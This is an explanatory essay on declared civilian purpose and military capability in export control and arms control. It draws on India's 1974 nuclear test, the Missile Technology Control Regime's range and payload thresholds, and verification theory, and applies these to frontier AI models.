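# Declared Civilian Purpose and Military Capability in Export Control and AI Governance

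## What "declared civilian purpose" and "capability" mean

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A rocket that launches satellites can share its engines with a missile, a laboratory that studies pathogens works with organisms that a weapons programme could use, and fishing boats have served as a maritime militia. Computer chips and general AI models are now dual-use too. A government that wants to restrain military uses without losing civilian ones has to decide whether to judge a technology by what its owner says it is for, what it can do, how people use it, or who receives it. These criteria can lead to different conclusions, and India's 1974 nuclear test is an early, well-documented example.

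### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device more than a hundred metres below the desert of Rajasthan. Two hours later the Indian Foreign Secretary, Kewal Singh, called in the American chargé d'affaires, Schneider. *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* reports that Singh announced a "peaceful nuclear explosion", described it as an experiment to keep India abreast of techniques for mining and earth moving, and insisted that India remained opposed to any military use. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe anyone could tell peaceful explosions from military ones.

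In November 1970, American officials gave India's Atomic Energy Commission a note, which Sisco (1972) attached to *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*. They argued that a device built for a harmless economic purpose would also work for destruction, so developing one was "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons". Indian representatives had argued that using an explosion to dig a canal or a reservoir was a peaceful use.

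The dispute over wording had legal consequences because of where the plutonium came from. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced it, CIRUS, and the United States had sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India had promised both countries to use these supplies for peaceful purposes. Abraham and Ramana, two scholars of the Indian nuclear programme writing in Frontline fifty years after the test, see that promise as one reason India called the explosion peaceful, since that would mean it had kept its word.

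Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, repeated the claim on American television that June, in an interview quoted in papers at the Ford Presidential Library. Later Indian statements described the test differently. Raja Ramanna, who had led the design work, told the Press Trust of India in 1997 that the test "was a bomb", a remark quoted at the start of the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001). After India tested weapons openly in 1998, the Government of India wrote in *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, "In 1974, we demonstrated our nuclear capability", while still maintaining that India had broken no agreement. Nobody disputes what the device could do, though people can still argue about what Indian leaders wanted in 1974.

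The American position seemed at odds with a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the summer of 1974, which capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons and left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. The Indian press took this as an admission that the two kinds of explosion differ. The State Department gave embassies a reply in *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*. If a state already has advanced weapons, it argued, special arrangements can help to check that a civil explosion is not a disguised weapons test. If a state is just starting out, any explosion adds to its weapons capability "regardless of motives or intentions". On this view, it is worth asking about a state's purpose only if the state already has an acknowledged weapons capability.

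### The terms

A system's *declared purpose* is the use that its maker, owner, buyer or a state says it is for. India's declared purpose for its 1974 nuclear device was mining and earth moving. *Capability* is what a system can be made to do, including in configurations its owner does not advertise. The CIRUS reactor could produce weapons plutonium from the start, however its backers described it, and according to the Nuclear Museum, it produced most of the plutonium in the 1974 device.

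*Conversion* means turning a civilian system into a military one, including the time and cost of doing so. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects documents with widely differing estimates for India. The head of Canada's atomic energy body thought preparations for a test would take three or four years, while other officials there thought a device would take a year at most. American intelligence estimated that a few days to a year would pass between a decision and a device.

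*Diversion* means moving an item from its declared user or use to another. Whether India diverted the CIRUS plutonium depends on whose definition of "peaceful" one accepts. According to the National Security Archive, India had insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives.

"Dual-use" has more than one meaning. The European Union's definition, given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The US definition adds terrorist uses. It appears in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls. The bureau's regulations also cover purely civilian items, according to the same document. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing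 the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace a looser usage that includes any well-meant technology with a harmful second use. Under that usage, a chatbot that helps a criminal write a ransom note is dual-use, even though no military is involved. Export-control officials generally use the civilian-and-military sense.

People also confuse what the maker says, what the present user intends and what a later user could do. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed any use of its products as weapons, but Boulanin and colleagues point out that armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. DJI may be sincere, but other people fly the drones. A farmer who buys one to photograph crops may be sincere too, but the farmer could later sell it or an army could requisition it.

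The same gap can appear within one government over time. When Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, opened a reactor at Trombay in 1957, he pledged that the country would not use atomic energy for evil ends, "whatever might happen". Abraham and Ramana have little doubt that Nehru would have considered exploding a nuclear device an immoral use. Within months of his death in 1964, a successor had in effect approved work on peaceful nuclear explosives. Judging Nehru's intentions correctly in 1957 would not have been enough to predict India's nuclear test in 1974.

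### Four tests

A regulator can build a rule on any of four kinds of fact.

| Test | How the rule works | Fact it needs | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Permits or forbids something according to what it is for | The real aim of the owner or user | A school lets pupils bring knives for cookery class and for nothing else |
| Capability | Applies once a technical threshold is met, whatever the purpose | A measurement of the item | Riders need a fuller licence above a certain engine size |
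| Conduct | Makes protection or suspicion depend on observed behaviour | A record of what people did | A shop detective follows a customer who keeps putting goods in a coat |
| Recipient or end use | Makes a sale depend on what the seller knows of the buyer or the intended use | Knowledge about the buyer | A shopkeeper refuses to sell spirits to an adult who is buying them for a child |

For CIRUS, the suppliers relied almost entirely on the purpose test. India's promise covered the reactor, but nobody had the right to inspect it, whereas the power reactors at Tarapur and in Rajasthan were subject to inspection. The legal annex to Sisco's paper therefore concluded in 1972 that if India used plutonium from a reactor that America had assisted, the plutonium would probably come from CIRUS, as it later did.

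There was some evidence of India's conduct, but not much. Canadian officials noticed that India had stopped publishing figures on plutonium production. In 1973 the American atomic energy representative in India grew suspicious when Ramanna kept turning down his requests to visit the main research centre for an experiment that the Indian side had already approved. Documents from the National Security Archive show that little came of these signs. In August 1972 American intelligence put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". After the explosion, internal reviewers called that judgement waffling and argued for 60 to 40. The analysts could estimate India's capability, though only within a wide range, but they put the odds on its purpose at about even.

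### Licences, exports and treaties

Governments usually apply these tests to trade through the export licence, which is permission to send particular goods, software or technology abroad. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an applicant in the European Union must name the end-user, the destination country and the end use, and must keep records for five years. An exporter needs a licence in two main cases. The first is when the item appears on a published list, which works as a capability test. The second is when the item is not listed but the authorities tell the exporter that it is, or may be, meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An *end-use control* is a requirement triggered by what the exporter knows about the recipient or the intended use.

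In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides on dual-use export applications, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State help review them, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. In fiscal 2023 the bureau processed nearly 38,000 applications, approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. These decisions depend heavily on what applicants declare, so officials also make checks. For arms, which fall under a separate State Department system, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the end-use cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable.

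Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, because weapons programmes often lack the knowledge of how to make something. Under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The University of Nevada, Reno, in *Deemed exports*, justifies the rule on the ground that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016), a person can release technology through a conversation, or by letting someone look at an item if that reveals the technology. The rule does not apply to US citizens and permanent residents, or to fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's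 *Deemed Exports* sets out. The European definition of an export includes emails and telephone calls to people outside the Union, and software made available to them online.

Unlike a licence, which binds a company, a treaty binds the states that join it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires member states without nuclear weapons to give up "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The last four words cover devices meant for peaceful use. India understood this, and one objection in *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, is that the restrictions on peaceful explosions were one-sided. India did not join, so the treaty did not bind it.

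India's separate agreements with its suppliers were binding, but they gave the suppliers little means of enforcement. The American lawyers found only one step in the nuclear field that was likely to have much effect if India broke its promise, which was to withhold enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station. India might then have refused to pay the $88 million it owed for the fuel and the plant. After the test, Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union filled the gap. A treaty or agreement can give its members a right to inspect and a reason to withdraw favours, but it cannot compel a state that never signed. If a state that did sign breaks its terms, the usual remedy is to stop supplying something that another country may be willing to sell.

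### AI models

All of these terms are hard to apply to general AI models. Developers train a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, which produces a large file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, that determine how the model responds to any input. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and can change it by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on new examples.

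Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and offer remote access through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude, or through a programming interface that other firms use to build products. The company can then see requests, refuse some and close accounts. In an *open-weight* release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them.

The choice matters for *safeguards*, the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can obtain. Filters and monitoring run on the company's servers, so they are not included with downloaded weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it. A model's capability, as defined above, therefore includes what it can do without its safeguards. An ordinary customer using a model on a company's servers may get much less than that. With open weights, the only remaining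 barrier is the effort of removing the safeguards.

CIRUS had a short list of products, and a supplier could at least say which ones it intended India to use. A model's developer has no such list. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, argues that general models make it easier to move from one field to another, so that a system for medical diagnosis might be adapted for battlefield triage and a customer-service model for intelligence analysis. Customers decide most of a model's uses after training, one request at a time, and firms that build on the model decide others that the developer may never hear about. A developer can therefore accurately declare a model "general-purpose," but a regulator learns almost nothing from this about how it will be used.

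Converting a civilian model to military use still takes work. Hickey lists research for particular military tasks, testing, hardware and integration into existing defence systems, and thinks that the difficulty of telling civilian from military use varies with the stage of development. Turning a chatbot into a targeting system would take time, but adapting one for a headquarters' drafting and analysis may require only new instructions, because offices everywhere already use these models for similar work.

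Developers can still publish a list of forbidden uses, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can partly enforce it by looking for violations and cutting people off. Once the weights are public, the developer largely loses that ability and is in much the same position as DJI.

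## What a declaration can tell an observer

An outsider usually learns nothing about military plans when a developer calls its model general-purpose or a government calls its nuclear test peaceful. The statement may be true, but a developer or government with military plans would usually have said the same thing.

### The arithmetic of a free statement

For illustration, suppose an observer thinks, before hearing from the owner, that a foreign programme has a 10% chance of being military. Of a hundred such programmes, ten would be military and ninety civilian. If all hundred owners declare a civilian purpose, the declarations do not help the observer tell the military programmes from the civilian ones, and the estimate stays at 10%.

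A declaration would help a little if some military owners were candid. If three of the ten admitted their purpose, seven of the ninety-seven owners still claiming to be civilian would have military programmes, so the estimate would fall to about 7%.

Physical evidence can be more informative than a declaration. Suppose that army guards at a commercial laboratory appear in 60% of military programmes and 5% of civilian ones. Among a hundred programmes, ten of them military, six military programmes and on average 4.5 civilian ones would have guards. An observer who sees the guards should therefore raise the estimated probability that the programme is military from 10% to 6 out of 10.5, or 57%. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the observer multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by twelve, because the guards are twelve times as common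 in military programmes. A declaration that everyone makes is equally common in both kinds of programme, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

Military owners can make a sign less informative by hiding it. If only 10% of them still post army guards, seeing guards raises the estimated chance that an owner is military to just 18%. Civilian owners can also weaken the sign unintentionally. If 30% of them hire army guards because of burglaries, the estimate is again 18%, even though military owners have changed nothing.

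The observer could also ask to inspect. A military owner who agrees risks exposure, while a civilian owner may lose only some time. Suppose that 90 of 100 owners are civilian and 10 are military, and that 90% of the civilian owners and 20% of the military ones agree. Then 81 civilian and 2 military owners accept, so acceptance lowers the estimated chance that an owner is military from 10% to about 2%. The other 9 civilian and 8 military owners refuse, so refusal raises it to 47%, which still leaves the owner slightly more likely to be civilian.

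That 47% depends on civilian owners having little to fear from inspectors. If 60% of them refused inspection, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal would raise the estimate only to 13%. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a real case of this kind in Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, but still obstructed the most intrusive international inspections. The paper attributes this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his regime and his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Inspectors needed to see his palaces and the office that hid the weapons programmes, but the same office ran his personal security. Some American analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting the regime, but senior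 officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons.

### Distinguishability and integration

The guards example depended entirely on how different military and civilian programmes look from outside. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call this *distinguishability* and compare it across technologies. They argue that almost everything has some military and some civilian use, so the label "dual-use" does not explain why states manage to limit some weapons but not others.

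They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical properties**, such as size and shape. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, while a microbe looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.
- **The development pathway**, meaning how far military and civilian versions share equipment and production methods.
- **Doctrine and deployment**, meaning where and how armed forces keep and use the technology compared with civilians.
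- **Conversion speed**, which matters because slow conversion gives others more time to notice.

Distinguishability can rise or fall as production methods change. Nuclear companies have begun to 3D-print reactor components. A visitor can tell less about what a workshop makes from its printers than from specialised moulds, so printing could help hide a weapons effort. But printers also generate digital records, which suppliers or inspectors could use to confirm that a plant makes only civilian parts.

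The other dimension is *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns about things the inspection was not meant to cover. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn how the country would produce drones in wartime and how its companies build their best power systems.

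States can face a *detection problem* when low distinguishability prevents them from seeing cheating without close access, and a *disclosure problem* when high integration means that close access would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail where both problems are severe, a combination they call the "dead zone".

### Twenty-four technologies

To test the idea, they coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Several changed character over time, and counting each period separately gives 29 cases.

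| Combination | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | The superpowers reached agreements |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, hypersonic vehicles | States limited some with inspections or narrow bans, and others not at all |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | States often reached agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
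| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Space technology, for example, moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, which involved frequent rendezvous and docking. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

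In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the forthcoming Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use it against satellites, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans may have been sincere, but they would have given the same assurance if they had planned to use the Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

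Military and civilian purposes are just as hard to tell apart in a nuclear programme, as the suppliers of CIRUS found. Yet most states let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian plants. Vaynman and Volpe think states accept this because nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet-backed inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also expected inspections to reassure Moscow that Bonn was not building a bomb.

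The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. Researchers using the codebook weigh the attributes and choose "high" or "low", which takes judgement and hides differences of degree. Only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of them produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because it has serious verification problems, but a sceptic could count it as an agreement that the theory did not predict.

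The coding also cannot separate the effect of technology from other changes. The superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but limited them in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that military missiles had come to look different from space rockets, while Vaynman's earlier article with Coe credited better surveillance satellites. Both changes happened, so the case cannot show how much each contributed. Vaynman has since written a book about political causes. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement.

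AI is not among the 24 technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe's view of it is an extrapolation. They left out anything that serves only as a component or improves other weapons, including electricity and computer chips. In a rough coding of the omitted items, they rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They explain that including such items would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because states had little reason to limit them. For AI, they expect that the signs of military use would be in a system's code, that inspectors would need access to its inner workings, and that states would refuse because the same algorithms have so many other uses.

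### Why a state refuses an inspection that would clear it

Coe and Vaynman give the underlying conflict a mathematical form. One state might secretly arm, and another wants to deter it with a deal that rewards restraint. In the simplest version, the observing state relies on satellites and spies, and the deal holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ, and G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The left-hand side is what the state stands to lose by cheating. S is the extra value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The state loses it if the effort succeeds and the weapon becomes visible, or if the effort fails but the observer detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor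 δ discounts the future.

Dual-use technology worsens both sides of the inequality. Fast conversion to military use raises λ, and with it the temptation to cheat, while resemblance to civilian activity lowers τ. If satellites and spies cannot detect enough, the suspected state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also discover weaknesses, and beyond some level of access the observing state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so two states that would each gain from a deal cannot make one.

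The algebra leaves out false alarms because Coe and Vaynman assume that the observer never mistakes honest behaviour for cheating. This assumption removes much of the dual-use problem. In the guards example, the estimate was 57% rather than 100% because some civilian laboratories also had army guards. Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had the same difficulty separating machinery for arms from machinery for general use. Vaynman and Volpe cite a historian's finding that the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, point out that British and French officials thought the inspections were adequate, though officials can be satisfied with a system that misses violations.

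Britain later opposed inspections of its own forces. Its Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which would have made France doubt British promises of protection. The great powers did limit battleships in the 1920s and 1930s, because spies could see battleships under construction, so no inspector had to enter a shipyard.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% have no oversight, and others rely on self-reporting that nobody checks. They see the lack of oversight as a political choice that leaves treaties fragile. That is probably right in some cases, but the naval treaties had no inspections because the signatories could already see what they needed to see.

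Sometimes negotiators find a level of access that works. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Checking from a distance was also hard, because two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, had identical first stages and the ban covered only the SS-20, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The Americans then devised a sensor for one production plant that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the others. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

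### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

AI could help observers check declarations by searching satellite images and computing records for signs that people would miss, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that it could also make agreement harder. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a deal that would require the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a set amount of computing. Software that can spot an undeclared run can also work out from the same records how a laboratory plans its experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A government would have to consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later, using better software.

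Daley then describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more access and so increase the fear of spying.

Technology cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two numbers reflected how much risk each government would accept, not a seismological calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. In the same way, the arithmetic above can lower an estimate to 2%, but someone still has to decide whether 2% is low enough.

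Daley's argument is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it, and some of the history is evidence against it. Better satellites helped the superpowers limit missiles, and the factory sensor made the 1987 treaty possible. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access an observer needs and the access the observed state can safely grant. Agreement becomes harder only if the second reduction is larger. The factory sensor worked because inspectors used it to answer one narrow question. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls *filterability*, meaning that the inspected side can verify what the monitors collected and kept. He says it remains a conjecture that anyone could achieve this against a hostile state.

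### Where a frontier model falls

A frontier model scores low on most attributes of distinguishability. It is physically a file of numbers, and someone looking at that file, or at the data centre that runs it, could not tell whether the model summarises contracts or intercepted messages.

Civilian and military systems also largely share a development pathway. Hickey observes that a computing cluster allocated to climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planning, though he still considers computing power the most promising input for telling the two purposes apart. Gupta and Reddie (2026) are more doubtful, arguing in *The LLM Mirage* that adversaries can build weaponisable systems for specific tasks with specialised data and widely available hardware. If so, huge training runs are a poor sign of military intent, since commercial laboratories carry them out routinely and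 many military programmes do not need them.

Deployment offers somewhat more evidence, because companies announce some of their military work. Help Net Security lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. An observer can learn from these announcements that a model developer has military partners, but not what the software does on a classified network.

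Conversion speed depends on the target. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that armed forces may in the future be able to convert some civilian AI systems in hours rather than months.

Integration is high, since the same model can serve schools, banks and armies, and adding a user costs little compared with training. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in the dead zone. Daley distinguishes the model from the industrial process that produces it. A large training cluster uses a lot of power and thousands of advanced chips, so outsiders can find it more easily than a biological laboratory. They can tell that someone is training a large model, but not its purpose.

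The worked example also fits frontier models badly, because it assumed that each programme was either military or civilian. A model sold to both hospitals and a defence ministry is both, so even a perfectly reliable sign of military use would not show whether a particular customer's work is civilian. An observer would have to look at individual uses.

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe suggested that states try to manage what others do with AI rather than limit who has it, and acknowledged that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Their 2025 chapter is more hopeful about making military systems recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry verifiable digital watermarks, run on distinct hardware or keep their reasoning open to audit. They think the cartel could work only if secret advantages in AI are small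 and short-lived. They also note that Iran's nuclear activities were harder to hide because it had already accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The watermark has the same weakness as a declaration, because a dishonest army would leave it off and describe the software as civilian. The absence of a watermark would reassure an observer only if auditors were likely to find unmarked military systems, and that would require access that states have so far been unwilling to grant.

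## Limits on capability whatever the purpose: missiles and space rockets

A government that cannot verify what a rocket is for can restrict exports of every rocket above a certain size. Thirty-five governments have agreed to do this in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement dating from 1987. They share a list of missile-related goods and a policy for exporting them, and each country applies both through its own laws. According to the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), each government individually judges its own exporters' licence applications. Members have agreed not to make a sale that another member has refused.

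### Where the 300 km and 500 kg line came from

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped India, Brazil and Pakistan, among others, with space and research rockets. In *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), CSIS missile specialist Tom Karako describes how that policy changed. Under President Ford, American arms control officials began to ask whether missiles should be treated separately from other weapons, and one of their studies set out two options. Washington could help only countries that agreed to keep their rockets peaceful, or it could organise export controls on missile technology. The first option resembled the promise India had given for the CIRUS reactor.

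South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles between 1978 and 1980, and in 1980 India launched a satellite on its own rocket, six years after its nuclear test. The Reagan administration chose export controls in 1982, and by 1985 it had agreed on the outline of those controls with the other G7 countries.

Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, quoted by Karako, explains the choice of 500 kg and 300 km. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group wanted to define a "nuclear-capable missile". A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a country of concern was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. It based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre to which it expected such missiles to spread. Planners there would want to keep launchers well back from the border and hit targets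 well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

The line therefore reflects what officials in 1983 expected a crude nuclear warhead to weigh and how far they expected a missile to travel in a small battlefield. A country with a lighter warhead or a closer enemy could pose a nuclear threat with a missile that falls below the line.

### What the rule forbids

The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* divide the listed goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, "regardless of their purpose". Category II covers less sensitive goods, including many engine parts, materials and instruments with ordinary industrial uses, and members consider those exports case by case.

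The MTCR's list of goods, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), puts space launch vehicles in the same entry as ballistic missiles, along with sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments upwards for a few minutes before falling back. The grouping makes sense because satellite launchers and long-range missiles need much the same things: powerful engines, stages that separate cleanly, and guidance that brings the payload to a precise speed and direction. A supplier that provides these to launch a weather satellite has also provided much of what a long-range missile needs.

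Governments can set aside the presumption of denial on "rare occasions". The recipient's government must then give binding assurances that it will use the item only for the stated purpose, will not modify or copy it, and will not pass it on without consent. The exporting government takes responsibility for ensuring that these assurances are kept. Factories for Category I systems are the only items that can never be exported, because a country that acquires a factory can become a supplier itself.

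Purpose still matters under the Guidelines, but mostly as a reason to refuse an export. If a government concludes that a buyer intends to use a missile to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it must presume denial, even if the missile is below the Category I threshold or not on any list. This is important because chemical and biological weapons, which the regime has covered since 1992, can weigh less than 500 kg. A peaceful purpose cannot take a rocket out of Category I, and can only help persuade a government to allow the export as a rare exception.

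Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime say they do not want to hold back other countries' space programmes or joint space projects, provided that these "could not contribute" to a means of delivering weapons of mass destruction. This condition removes most of the allowance, because it depends on what a programme could contribute, whatever its managers intend. A country can buy satellites, ground stations or launches on somebody else's rocket without acquiring a missile, but one that wants to buy its own launcher will rarely meet the condition.

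### Capability means the best configuration

A rocket has no single range, because it flies further with a lighter load. Consider a hypothetical single-stage rocket that weighs 500 kg empty, holds 1,400 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,158 metres per second. The rocket equation gives the speed it reaches when the propellant runs out:

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass once the propellant is used up, and ln is the natural logarithm. With an 800 kg payload the rocket weighs 2,700 kg at launch and 1,300 kg at burnout, so it reaches a speed v of about 1,577 metres per second. If one ignores air resistance, the speed lost to gravity during the burn and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range is v²/g, or 254 km, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

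| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass at burnout | Speed at burnout | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 2,700 kg | 1,300 kg | 1,577 m/s | 254 km |
| 650 kg | 2,550 kg | 1,150 kg | 1,718 m/s | 301 km |
| 500 kg | 2,400 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,889 m/s | 364 km |

A manufacturer could honestly advertise this rocket as a way to send 800 kg of instruments 254 km, which is below the 300 km threshold. A customer could remove 300 kg of instruments and send the remaining 500 kg a distance of 364 km. Governments that follow the Annex must take this trade-off between range and payload into account, so the rocket belongs in Category I.

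The Annex also rules out other ways of understating the rocket's range. It defines range as the maximum that the design allows with full tanks, on the trajectory that carries the rocket furthest, whatever limits the operator has set. If the manufacturer promised to load only 1,200 kg of propellant, the rocket would fly 295 km with a 500 kg payload, but regulators would still count 364 km because the buyer could fill the tank. If a university fired the rocket straight up to study the atmosphere, it would climb about 182 km and come down near the launch pad. Regulators would again count 364 km, because the university, or anyone who took the rocket, could tilt the launcher.

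This measure avoids arguments over the owner's intentions. But it needs a good estimate of performance, and the example leaves out losses that would shorten a real flight. A licensing officer would have to simulate the flight of a rocket this close to the limit, using design data the manufacturer supplies.

A fixed limit also encourages manufacturers to design products that fall just below it, as chip makers have done with performance thresholds for processors. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, while the version its own army uses flies considerably further.

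The test also covers some weapons that few people worry about. Karako's example is Arrow 3, an Israeli missile that shoots down other missiles. A strict reading of the MTCR blocked its export for years, because a buyer might in principle have turned its booster into an offensive missile. As Karako points out, a country that wanted an offensive missile could get one far more cheaply. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close American allies, so that export decisions would depend more on who the recipient is than on what the rocket can do.

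### American policy since 2025

For decades the United States was stricter than the Guidelines required. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen, a former senior State Department official who worked on these controls, writes that from 1993 Washington generally refused to support any launcher programme outside the MTCR. Inside the MTCR, it helped only programmes it had already supported before 1987, chiefly those of the European Space Agency and Japan. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the United States would not sell complete launchers even to MTCR members unless they were founders.

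President Biden changed this on 3 January 2025. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), officials consider exports to the space launcher programmes of "select and vetted" partners case by case, whether governments or companies run them. The United States still refuses to export complete factories and generally refuses to support large military missiles in countries outside the regime. That March a Commerce Department official told a conference that many applications the department had once rejected would now pass easily, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025). Officials would still review each transaction, including whether the technology could end up in a military programme.

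Washington can therefore help a country outside the MTCR build a space launcher while refusing to help it build a missile of the same size, but it must then rely on the partner's declared purpose and its own judgement of the partner. Van Diepen objects that Western governments have opposed Iranian and North Korean launchers by arguing that launchers and missiles are interchangeable. If the United States now distinguishes between the two for its friends, he argues, other suppliers can do the same for theirs and send missile technology abroad "in the guise of" space technology.

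Sean Wilson, a former director of international space policy at the White House, takes the opposite view in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*. He argues that the old policy was the anomaly because it turned a presumption of denial, which governments may overcome, into a flat refusal, even for close allies. The text of the Guidelines supports him on this point but does not resolve Van Diepen's worry about how other governments will use the same discretion.

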